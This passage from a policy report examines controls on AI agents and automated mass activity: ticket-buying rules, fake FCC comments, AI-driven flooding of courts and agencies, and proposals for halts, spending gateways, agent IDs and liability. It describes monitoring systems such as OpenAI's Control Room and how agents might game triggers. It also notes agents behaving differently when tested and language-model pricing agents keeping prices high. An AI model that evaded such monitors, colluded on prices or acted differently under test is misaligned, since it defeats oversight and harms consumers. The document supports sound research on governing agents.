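But the bill doesn't deal with agents that operate the user's own browser, as Comet does. It assumes that agents will use a separate interface built for them. If that interface is slow or lacks some of the site's functions, developers may prefer to keep running their agents in the user's browser. Whether they do would depend largely on how strictly the FTC enforced the requirement that access for agents be "functionally equivalent."

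The bill also leaves open who pays when an agent makes a mistake. If a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books a room at twice the expected price, the user, the hotel, the booking site or the agent's developer could have to cover the loss. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that existing rules on unauthorized payments don't fit well, because the user did authorize the agent. The bill is before the Senate Commerce Committee.

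### A ticket agent that keeps to the limit

Suppose a fan who plans to attend a concert tells an agent to buy two tickets when the sale opens at 10 a.m. The fan has one account, and the purchase limit is six tickets. The agent stays within the limit, and the fan is the sort of buyer the limit exists to protect.

An AI agent that buys two tickets for a fan, within the seller's limit, may still break other rules. Ticketmaster's terms have long prohibited buying tickets with automated software, so the fan could lose the tickets or the account. The BOTS Act could also apply, because it prohibits evading the controls that protect a seller's ordering rules, not only those that enforce ticket limits. An agent that waits its turn and meets no barrier probably circumvents nothing. If it solves a CAPTCHA that the seller uses to keep software out, the FTC would have a plausible case, although it seems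 unlikely to pursue someone over two tickets. If the fan solves the CAPTCHA and the agent does the rest, it is less clear whether the Act applies.

The developer's legal position is also uncertain. In 2007 Ticketmaster won against RMG, a company that supplied brokers with ticket-buying software. Goldman asks whether the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would now leave Ticketmaster with claims only against the brokers who ran such software. The reasoning may not have that effect, because Ticketmaster relied on several legal theories and RMG seems to have kept helping its customers after supplying the software.

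The agent could be legal and still be unfair to other fans, because in a first-come sale it has the same speed advantage as a bot.

Agents would also bring in more buyers. Suppose 40,000 fans would each spend an hour in an online queue for one of 10,000 tickets, so each has a 25% chance. Another 60,000 people would buy a ticket but wouldn't wait an hour for it. If agents can do the waiting, all 100,000 take part and the chance falls to 10%. The most devoted fans lose the advantage their patience gave them, even though nobody has used a false name or exceeded a ticket limit.

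A random draw would remove the advantage of speed without excluding anyone's agent, so a seller could hardly justify banning agents for their speed under the proportionality test. The seller would have a better argument if it couldn't tell the fan's agent from one of a broker's thousand accounts. It could then reasonably insist on knowing that each agent acts for a different person.

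## Mass submissions to government: fake comments and AI-written filings

A US agency that proposes a regulation generally has to let anyone comment and must consider what they send, whereas a ticket seller can turn away a buyer it can't identify.

### Twenty-two million comments on net neutrality

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed repealing its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies more for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million comments. Four years later, New York Attorney General Letitia James found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

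Broadband for America, an industry group whose website listed AT&T and Comcast as members, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, or about 49 cents each. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports that the group hired six lead-generation companies to recruit supporters of the repeal with prizes such as gift cards. The companies instead made up comments and signed them with real people's names, which one company took from a data breach.

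On the other side, a 19-year-old college student in California used software to submit 7.7 million comments under false names, all in favor of keeping the rules. James's office could not find out who sent another 1.6 million fakes on that side. In total, about 9.3 million fakes supported the rules and 8.5 million opposed them, leaving about 4 million comments that were probably genuine.

According to internal documents, the industry campaign was meant to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. James found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud," so they had not broken New York law, although the organizers had ignored warning signs. Three lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million in 2021. Three more agreed to pay a total of $615,000 two years later, according to Insurance Journal (2023). Together these penalties exceeded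 the cost of the campaign, but they fell on the contractors, not on the group that had paid for the comments.

### Why the duty to consider comments survived

Reading 22 million comments one by one would have been hopeless, but most were copies. Balla, Bull and colleagues (2022) report in *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* that only about 6% were unique. On nine occasions, more than 75,000 comments arrived in the same second.

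The law also doesn't treat comments as votes. Agencies must consider the "relevant matter presented," as an administrative law official explained in Federal News Network's *Agencies are looking for effective ways to deal with mass comments*. They need to answer an argument only once, whether one person or a million people make it. In letters to senators in January 2018, Pai said the agency didn't decide by counting the comments on each side and had never verified commenters' identities (FCC, 2018). He added that the repeal order did not rely on comments that merely stated support or opposition.

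Pai had an obvious interest in playing down the fraud, but his legal point is sound, because another million copies of the same sentence add nothing that an agency has to answer. Balla and colleagues also concluded that mass and fake comments were not a crisis for US rulemaking, and knew of no evidence that such comments had done widespread harm.

This approach disadvantages ordinary commenters. Vice reported that the final order cited no consumer comments, and pointed out that most organizations able to make the kind of legal argument the FCC wanted were telecom companies. The roughly 4 million genuine commenters may have had no more influence than the fakes. The FCC could still meet its duty to consider comments because that duty never required it to find out how many people held each view.

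People still pay attention to the total number of comments, which has grown. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, counted comments published on Regulations.gov, the main federal site for proposed rules. The average rose from about 46,000 a year in 2000–2007 to 1.52 million in 2016–2025, excluding the FCC, which runs its own system. A few proposals that attract organized campaigns account for much of this.

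Until September 2026, people could inflate the comment count on Regulations.gov without any software. Anyone who attached a file could state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the total. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) report testing this on one proposal, whose count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a plan to change federal grant rules, when the real number was about 164,000. The agency that runs the site has since stopped asking how many people a file represents.

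Official advice to agencies has included removing duplicates with software and using reCAPTCHA to keep bots out, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (2021). CAPTCHAs have since lost most of their value, and duplicates are easy to find only when campaigns reuse the same text. Schneier on Security (2021) noted that investigators had caught the fake comments of 2017 because they were crude, and warned that AI could produce millions of comments that seem genuine.

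If all 18 million fake comments had been worded differently, reading them at one minute each would have taken 300,000 hours, or about 150 years of full-time work. Software can group comments by argument as well as by wording, so an agency might still cope. An agency would have more trouble with a campaign that used AI to raise thousands of different, plausible objections, since each could need its own answer.

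### Eighty-four surges in 11 jurisdictions

An agency can answer a thousand similar comments together, but a court usually has to decide each claim separately. Schmitz and colleagues looked across government for signs of flooding, which they define as an AI-enabled rise in the number or complexity of requests that strains the service receiving them. They used AI models to search 13 areas of government in 12 countries and listed 2,288 candidate services.

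A service entered the dataset only if AI could plausibly make requests easier, there was evidence that demand had changed, and an official or a reputable outside source had attributed the change to AI. A person reviewed each case before it was included or removed. Only 84 services passed, fewer than 4% of the candidates, mainly because nobody had publicly linked the others to AI. Government officials made the link in 58 cases, and the other 26 rest entirely on outside sources, such as news organizations and legal publications.

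Longer or more complex requests were more common than extra ones:

| What changed | Cases |
|---|---|
| More requests, and longer or more complex ones | 42 |
| Only longer or more complex requests | 34 |
| Only more requests | 8 |

In 87% of cases, people used AI to write the text and then handled the rest of the process themselves. *RADAR* (Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda, 2026), a World Bank study of 166 countries, found a pattern that fits this. In every country, chatbots were better at explaining public services than AI agents were at reaching the right page of a government website. The agents had only one service to find, usually birth certificates, and developers have released better models since the tests in March 2026. Difficulty using government websites may therefore not limit requests for much longer.

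#### What the dataset can't show

Schmitz and colleagues make no claim about how common flooding is or how much of any surge AI caused. Only 25 of the cases have figures for volume over time, and in some of those, volume started rising before ChatGPT came out in 2022. But they argue that any other explanation would require many sources to have independently and wrongly blamed AI.

That argument is weaker than it sounds, because the sources aren't fully independent. Officials in different countries read the same news about AI, which gives them a convenient explanation for a backlog. The dataset probably also misses many real cases, because a form that AI filled in looks like any other form. Long legal letters in a chatbot's style are easier to notice, which could make long texts seem more typical of flooding than they are.

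### Courts, information requests and consultations

Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, saw their caseload rise by 55% in 2025 and attributed most of the increase to AI-generated claims. Some letters were more than 4,000 pages long. At a minute a page, a judge would need about 67 hours to read one. These courts are especially exposed because a successful claim can be worth a lot to the claimant, and each claim creates work that the courts are legally required to do.

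The Australian government considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, citing a wave of AI-generated ones. Opposition politicians called its planned changes undemocratic. Someone who uses AI to write a request may still have a good reason to see the document, so counting AI-written requests doesn't show how many were frivolous.

Japanese officials handled a surge of responses to consultations on the national energy plan by blocking some internet addresses and dismissing responses in batches. According to Schmitz and colleagues, these measures appeared to work. But blocking an address can shut out other people on the same network, as early spam blocklists did. A court could hardly dismiss claims in batches, because it owes each claimant a decision.

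### When every filing gets longer

Limiting each person to a certain number of filings seems an obvious remedy, but it controls only part of the work. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the condition for proper review as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of filings in a period, L is the reviewer time each one needs, and C is the total reviewer time available.

Suppose an office has 10,000 hours of reviewer time a year and receives 1,000 filings that need five hours each, which takes up half its capacity. Each year after that, the number of filings grows by 20% and the time each one needs grows by 25%. The last column shows what happens if a cap holds the number of filings at 1,000.

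| Year | Filings without a cap | Hours per filing | Total hours without a cap | Total hours with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 5.0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 | 1,200 | 6.3 | 7,500 | 6,250 |
| 2 | 1,440 | 7.8 | 11,250 | 7,813 |
| 3 | 1,728 | 9.8 | 16,875 | 9,766 |
| 4 | 2,074 | 12.2 | 25,313 | 12,207 |

Without a cap, the office runs out of time in year 2. Either the cap or doubling the staff would delay this to year 4. After that the office is overloaded, although the number of filings has never risen.

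A cap on the number of filings can also make each one longer. Someone who may file only once has a reason to include everything, and with AI the extra pages take almost no effort to write. Patent applicants have behaved similarly. In 2008 the European Patent Office introduced fees for extra claims, the numbered statements that define what a patent protects. Applicants then filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Where patent offices charge for claims but effectively not for length, the accompanying descriptions have been getting longer for two decades.

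An agency that limits the number of filings can also limit their length. Naito expects applicants to respond by using AI to pack the same material into fewer, denser pages. But a reviewer can spend only so long on one page, so the two limits together should control most of the workload. The bigger problem is fairness, since some people have complicated cases and need the space.

Naito would instead score each filing on features that software can count, such as pages and references, and cap reviewers' total hours. People whose filings exceed the normal score or number would face an extra burden for each one. One example is making them wait in person at an office for several hours, but Naito doesn't recommend this because it would be hard on disabled people and those who live far away.

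In Naito's simulation, the scores and a limit on filings together delayed overload by a median of three years compared with only adding reviewers. If applicants learned to beat the score within about six years, the advantage disappeared in most runs. These results depend on assumed growth rates. When Naito assumed that review time per filing didn't grow, a limit on filings alone prevented overload for at least 30 years. The case against a simple cap therefore depends on whether filings keep getting harder to review. Nobody has measured this directly, but 76 of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected involve longer or more complex requests.

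### What governments have done

Governments had responded explicitly to AI-related demand in 56% of the cases, often with small measures such as guidance on using AI. They added friction in 14 cases, changed the service itself in 13 and introduced AI tools in 21. The main options differ in how soon an office can use them and whom they burden.

| Response | How soon it can start | Effect on the workload | Main side effect |
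|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | Quickly, if the office already takes payments | Fewer filings | Deters people who can't spare the money |
| Cap per person | Quickly, if the office knows who is filing | Fewer filings, but not shorter ones | Blocks people with several good claims |
| Identity check | Quickly for a basic check, much longer for a national digital identity | Makes caps enforceable and fake names harder to use | Excludes people without the right documents or devices |
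| Redesigned form | Often years | Shorter filings that are easier to process | May leave no room for unusual circumstances |
| AI in processing | Fairly soon for single tasks | More filings handled per employee | Possible errors and decisions that are harder to explain |

The redesigns so far have been modest. South Korea, for example, introduced a service for checking that the case numbers in court filings are real. Larger changes, such as connecting government databases so that people don't have to apply, usually require new laws and cooperation between agencies, and have taken some countries decades.

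Most of the AI tools handle a single step. Brazilian officials use AI to detect fake medical certificates in disability claims, and British planners use it to analyze the sentiment of public comments. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) describes concern that US agencies' own use of AI could make their decisions harder to explain and defend. In the net neutrality dispute, the FCC's defense was that it had dealt with every serious argument. In a similar dispute, an agency that let a model sort the comments would also have to show that the model hadn't missed a serious argument.

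Adding friction is the fastest option in an emergency, and Schmitz and colleagues expect it to stop most flooding. They also expect governments to choose it by default, because a redesign can't be ready in time once a surge has started. But friction may not stop someone who is deliberately trying to overwhelm an office, and one form of it, charging a fee, is illegal for welfare applications in many countries.

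### Who a barrier keeps out

The 2017 comments illustrate why friction falls hardest on people with little money. If the FCC had charged $1 per comment, the California student would have owed $7.7 million and presumably would have given up. Broadband for America's cost would have risen from 49 cents a comment to $1.49, so its $4.2 million would still have bought about 2.8 million fakes. Many of the 4 million genuine commenters would probably not have paid, because they were short of money or because one comment among millions didn't seem worth a dollar and the trouble of paying it. The fee would have greatly reduced the number of comments, but the industry campaign could easily have ended up with a larger share of them.

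Other barriers can have the same effect. A law firm can send a junior employee to an in-person appointment at little cost, but an hourly worker may lose half a day's pay to attend.

One Dutch measure is better targeted. Homeowners can object to the official valuation of their property, and companies had been filing objections for them in return for a fee. The government stopped these companies from collecting fees on certain requests, which removes the profit from filing in bulk but leaves owners free to object. Some good objections will probably still be lost, because some owners would never have filed without a company's help.

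### Claims that people were entitled to make

Many of the extra filings may be the kind the law was written for, from people with good claims who used to find filing too much trouble. On this view the surge isn't abuse, and a barrier that ends it takes away access these people have only just gained. Schmitz and colleagues accept much of this. They regard easier access as a benefit of AI and want governments to build capacity early to avoid needing new barriers.

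Whether this view is right about a particular service depends on how many of the additional filings succeed. Suppose a court used to receive 1,000 claims a year and upheld 300. Claims then rise by 55%, as in Germany, to 1,550. If the court now upholds 465, the additional claims are as good as the old ones. If it upholds 380, about 15% of the additional claims are good, and if it still upholds 300, none are. This comparison assumes that the judges' standards and the strength of the original claims haven't changed, but it would be a much better guide than the size of the backlog.

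Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that claimants' chance of success in the German courts had increased, but this doesn't show that it had fallen. If it stayed the same, the new claimants win as often as everyone else, which suggests that the same share of them had previously been missing out on valid claims.

But valid claims take up just as much of a judge's time, and AI makes them harder to find. A well-argued legal letter used to suggest that somebody with training had thought the case worth pursuing. Now a hopeless claim can come with equally polished arguments, and people with urgent, valid claims wait longer behind it. The case for letting everyone file is therefore also a case for spending more on review, because otherwise the government will disappoint many of the people it means to help.

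### Preprints and peer review

Researchers face the same problem with scientific papers. Naito cites a study of more than two million preprints, which are papers posted online before formal review. Once authors began using language models, they posted more papers than before. The smallest increase for any group was 23.7% and the largest was 89.3%, with differences between disciplines and between authors of different backgrounds. From January to August 2026, mathematicians submitted 33.5% more papers to arXiv, the largest preprint site in their field, than in the same months of 2025. These counts don't measure the quality of the additional papers.

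Reviewers also use AI. An estimated 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference, appeared to be written entirely by AI. About one in 20 papers accepted at two other computer science conferences in 2025 had passed review with at least two references that AI had probably invented.

In 2025 arXiv stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review. In 2026 it limited each submitter to two papers a month. An author who wrote four papers a year and increased that by 89% would still write fewer than eight, far below the annual maximum of 24. The limit mainly stops people who submit in bulk, so arXiv would still have to handle any rise in output from everyone else.

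## Applying these controls to AI agents: proposals, tests and objections

arXiv can limit authors to two papers a month because every paper arrives through its own website under a submitter's name. Controls on trading relied on similar advantages. Brokers could check orders because their customers had no other way to reach an exchange, and exchanges could halt trading because it took place on their own computers. Researchers now propose halts, action limits, identification and liability for AI agents, which often work in places where nobody has that kind of control.

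*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. In the first, a single company runs all the agents, for example to process its insurance claims. In the second, several companies' agents meet under shared rules, as they would on an online marketplace. A stock exchange most resembles this setting. In the third, agents meet on the open web, where nobody has authority over all of them.

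In mid-2026, the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted mostly used agents for internal work or narrow customer service tasks. They rarely connected agents to one another on purpose, so much of the evidence about agents trading with each other comes from simulations.

### Experiments with markets of agents

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft built a simulated market in which some agents shopped for customers and others sold for restaurants or contractors. A customer's agent could search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive offers and pay. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating.

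A purchase was worth twice the items' average price if it met every requirement, and nothing otherwise. Suppose a customer wants outdoor seating and a dish that costs $12 on average. Buying the dish for $11 at a restaurant with outdoor seating gains the customer $13, while buying it for $9 at one without outdoor seating loses the customer $9. Search results showed only names and descriptions, so the agents had to ask about details like price and seating.

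The experiment tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three smaller open models. When the agents started from the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Results got worse when agents had more options. In the restaurant market, raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 cut customers' total gains by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

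Agents gave far too much weight to which offer arrived first. They accepted the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, though it was 4.5 times in the mildest case, when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. These rates don't show how much customers lost, which depends on how much better the later offers were. But a restaurant selling to such agents would have more reason to buy faster computers than to cut its prices, much as a trading firm pays for a faster link to Chicago.

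The results also suggest a remedy. When the strongest models saw three identical businesses together in a list of search results, they chose almost evenly among them, whatever the order. Offers, however, arrived one at a time. A marketplace could hold offers for, say, ten seconds and deliver them together, a form of batch processing. The experiment didn't test such a rule, so this is only a plausible guess. Its agents also couldn't learn from earlier purchases. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the exact figures are probably out of date.

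*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) describes an experimental asset market made up of AI agents. The agents expected recent price movements to continue, and their trades followed those expectations very closely. If many agents in a real market did this, a fall in price would lead to more selling. Changes to the agents' prompts could make the market steadier, but the paper does not settle whether that would work in a market that also includes people.

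### Automatic halts

An agent may think too slowly to protect itself. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reports that one trading system built on language models took more than four minutes to reach a decision. In the 2010 flash crash, Accenture's shares collapsed in less than half that time. The paper recommends separating the slow reasoning from simple preset rules that can act at once. An agent that passes its loss limit should stop trading instead of selling what it holds, which would avoid forced sales at absurd prices. The drawback is a few false halts per hour in calm markets, a rate the operator can adjust by moving the threshold.

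*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes halts for entire markets of AI agents. Possible triggers include a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group using an unusual share of computing resources, and a burst of newly created tools. The response would start with higher fees or rate limits for the agents involved and could go as far as pausing all nonessential activity.

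None of these triggers is as clear as a 7% fall in the S&P 500. If an airline cancels 100 flights, thousands of passengers' agents may try to rebook within seconds, which looks a lot like an attack. Suppose a marketplace checks for trouble every minute and has real trouble five times a year. If its test catches all five cases but also gives a false alarm in one minute out of 10,000, the marketplace will halt about 58 times a year, and about 53 of those halts will be mistakes. Starting with a rate limit rather than a halt makes each mistake less disruptive.

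Reid and colleagues recommend keeping some triggers secret so that agents can't game them. Stock exchanges publish theirs and accept the risk of a magnet effect. Secrecy might reduce that risk, but honest businesses would find it harder to plan for a halt.

A stock market is fairly easy to stop because unfilled orders can wait, but an agent stopped after canceling one hotel and before booking another leaves its user without a room. Reid and colleagues suggest saving checkpoints to which an agent can return. When an operator stops an agent, the signal should also reach any other agents it has started, or they may keep running unsupervised. A time limit on each agent would stop any that the signal doesn't reach.

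#### OpenAI's 35-second stop

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, in use at OpenAI, that tracks research jobs, including model training and tests of agents, and stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model at work. If they find a serious problem, they send the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, the server checks its permission and refuses. The delay comes from a cache, or temporary store, of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

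If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse all the requests it covers until it is working again. Citigroup's check on duplicate orders instead let orders through when it failed.

Thirty-five seconds is slow by trading standards. At its average rate of loss, Knight Capital would have lost about $6 million in that time, but that is only a little over 1% of its actual loss. The 35 seconds also start only when a person or a monitoring model decides to intervene.

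The system works because a model can't take another step without output from OpenAI's servers. The system can't recall an email an agent has already sent, and it probably can't stop an ordinary program the agent has started elsewhere. A similar system would not work on a model running on its owner's computer.

#### Stopping agents across companies

An agent's owner might also switch to another provider, much as orders for Procter & Gamble shares went to other exchanges in 2010. Reid and colleagues conclude that no single operator can stop a failure from spreading through shared marketplaces, tool directories and identity services. The legal protection for an operator that shuts down a shared service to contain the damage is also unclear.

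In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan argues that companies have weak incentives to reduce the risk of a wider failure. They will build controls that make an agent more useful to its buyer, such as spending limits and undo functions, but few people choose an agent because it reduces that risk. Chan therefore sees a stronger case for government involvement here than in most other infrastructure for agents, but thinks governments should mainly monitor the problem for now.

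### Limits checked before an agent acts

Under the Market Access Rule, the broker is a gateway that every order must pass through. A company can build a similar gateway for its own agents if they can act only through its systems. Reid and colleagues suggest hard limits on how fast an agent acts, how many resources it uses in total and how often it calls outside tools, but they acknowledge that these limits are difficult to set.

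The gateway has to check each important action as it happens. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a company authorizes an agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then realizes it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only when the negotiation began several days earlier, so it agrees to a price above the new limit, and the company can't cancel the deal on its own.

Agents that start other agents need a shared limit. Suppose a user allows an agent to spend $500, and the agent starts ten helpers. If each helper sees that $500 remains and they all place orders at once, they can spend $5,000. The gateway has to set the money aside as soon as a helper places an order, just as a broker has to count orders that haven't traded yet.

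Payment networks could be useful gateways because so many purchases depend on them. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the card issuer see that an agent made a purchase. A bank could then set a separate limit for agents without understanding anything they write.

A spending limit does much less to prevent harm that doesn't involve money. A gateway can count emails, but it can't easily detect whether one reveals a trade secret. Companies can send doubtful actions to a human reviewer, but if 50 agents each refer six actions an hour, and each action takes a minute to check, the reviewer gets five hours of work every hour. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for reviewers and slowing the agents down when the load exceeds it. They also suggest adding known errors to the queue to check whether reviewers catch them, which might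 have exposed Citigroup's problem with ignored warnings much earlier.

A second AI model could do some of the checking, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

Checks also take time, and Tomašev and colleagues worry that safer agents will lose business to faster ones. In a market like the Microsoft simulation, a seller that spent a few extra seconds on checks could lose most of its sales. Tomašev and colleagues propose safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more. Requiring every agent to run checks would probably be more dependable, for the same reason that the SEC didn't leave pre-trade controls to each broker.

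They also suggest a tiny tax on messages between agents. At a tenth of a cent per message, a 20-message negotiation would cost two cents, while a million messages sent to probe for weaknesses would cost $1,000. Email postage failed partly because it was hard to collect. A marketplace that already bills its members could collect this tax much more easily. However, someone who hijacked an agent could still spend its owner's money.

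### Tracing an agent to its owner

Tomašev and colleagues would admit an agent to their market only if it had an unforgeable ID linked to its owner's verified legal identity. The same rule would apply to any agents it created.

An agent's ID also needs to link it to its owner. Reid and colleagues report that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly one person for every 88 agents. One owner's agents could recommend each other and build a false reputation unless the reputation system can detect that they share an owner.

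Each running copy of an agent also needs its own ID. If 50 copies of a purchasing agent share one login, the records may show that one of them placed a bad order but not which one, or for whom. When agents from two companies are involved, each company holds only part of the record. Reid and colleagues propose that each company sign its part of a shared log, so that neither company can later deny or change what it recorded.

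The open web has no widely trusted body to issue these IDs. Reid and colleagues compare the task to the work of Let's Encrypt, which issues websites free certificates for encrypted connections and became almost universal. But Let's Encrypt only has to check who controls a domain, which software can do. Checking an owner's legal identity costs more and raises privacy concerns. Withdrawing an ID is also difficult without a central body to announce it. Current decentralized systems make IDs expire quickly instead, which doesn't suit an agent that runs for months.

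Chan expects companies to build most identification systems, because websites want to admit useful agents and block malicious ones. Governments would mainly need to let those systems check official IDs. The argument seems right for a shop that wants to sell to agents, but less convincing where an agent gets better treatment by passing as a person, as Amazon's dispute with Perplexity suggests.

### Who pays for the harm

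Tracing an agent achieves little unless somebody has to answer for what it does. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) approaches this problem through the law and economics of agency, which deal with people who act on someone else's behalf. In one example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. The user doesn't specify which methods are off limits, how often the agent should report back, or who pays if it harms somebody.

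Kolt argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work well on agents that act at great speed and scale and make decisions nobody can interpret. Making agents visible and supporting liability for their actions would, in Kolt's view, require new technical and legal infrastructure.

Fining software is pointless, so the cost has to fall on its developer, the person or company that deploys it, or the platform where it acts. A sensible starting point is to make whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply pay for it. For example, a company that gives its agent an unlimited budget should pay when the agent overspends.

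But suppose a flaw in a model costs 100,000 users $50 each, and the developer could have fixed it for $1 million. The total loss is $5 million, but no user could have fixed the flaw, and few would sue over $50. The developer should be liable in this case, and a regulator or a group lawsuit would probably have to enforce that liability. It is better to hold a platform liable when it can see a pattern across many accounts, as Ticketmaster allegedly could.

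Some harm has no obvious culprit. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German gas stations that adopted pricing software. In areas with two or three competitors, profit margins rose by about 36%, although the programs could not communicate directly. In simulations, agents based on language models have also learned to keep prices high. The agents' owners profit from high prices, so they have little reason to investigate, and there may be no agreement between them for a court to find. The marketplace's operator is better placed to notice when sellers' prices keep rising together.

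Liability also works only if whoever is responsible can pay. The ticket broker Elite Events couldn't afford most of its penalty. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent's owner put down a deposit before the agent takes on high-stakes tasks, and lose it if an independent AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently. This would ensure that some money was available, but it would shut out people who can't afford the deposit. An attacker who fooled the overseer could also make an honest owner lose the deposit.

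### Where the analogy breaks down

No proposal for a general halt or compulsory IDs can work on the open web yet. An exchange can measure trouble by a fall in prices, admits only licensed members and runs the computers on which trading takes place, while the open web has none of these features. Tomašev and colleagues avoid the difficulty by assuming a market separated from the open internet and real financial systems. They acknowledge that agents are useful because they affect the outside world, and that every connection that lets them do so weakens the separation.

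The objection is much weaker inside one company or marketplace, where the operator can see every action. US exchanges had no common rule for pausing trading in a share before the flash crash either, but the SEC could quickly approve one because it had authority over all of them. Nobody has comparable authority over agents, although payment networks and the largest model providers could each control much of what agents do. Neither could do much about an agent that runs an open model on its owner's computer and uses only free services.

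Another objection is that spam was unwanted, whereas many agents do what legitimate users ask. This is a strong argument against filters that treat all automated traffic as bad, since they would block people's shopping and flight changes along with the abuse. It also means that halting agents by mistake does more harm. But it doesn't rule out action limits, because brokers have to check orders even though most of them are legitimate.

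Legitimate agents can also cause trouble together. Reid and colleagues imagine agents that shop for the cheapest provider in a market such as insurance. One insurer cuts its price slightly, and many agents switch to it. It raises its price in response, so they all move to the next insurer, which does the same. IDs and liability are little help here because no agent has done anything wrong. Reid and colleagues suggest a compulsory delay before each transaction. If the delay were the same for every agent, insurers would have time to react but the agents would still move together, so spreading the switches randomly over several days would probably work better.

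The hardest objection to answer is that older bots did one task in a fixed way, while an agent can write acceptable text and try something else when a rule blocks it. This defeats filters and halts that depend on recognizing suspicious wording or behavior. It also weakens the case for safety certificates. Reid and colleagues point out that a test can show that an agent has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one, especially if the agent behaves differently when tested.

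Spammers and ticket brokers adapted too, because people ran the bots. Agents will probably adapt faster and more cheaply, but that matters less for controls that don't depend on what an agent writes. For example, a $500 limit blocks a $600 payment however the agent words its request. An agent could still split the payment between two accounts, so the bank also has to know that both accounts belong to the same owner.
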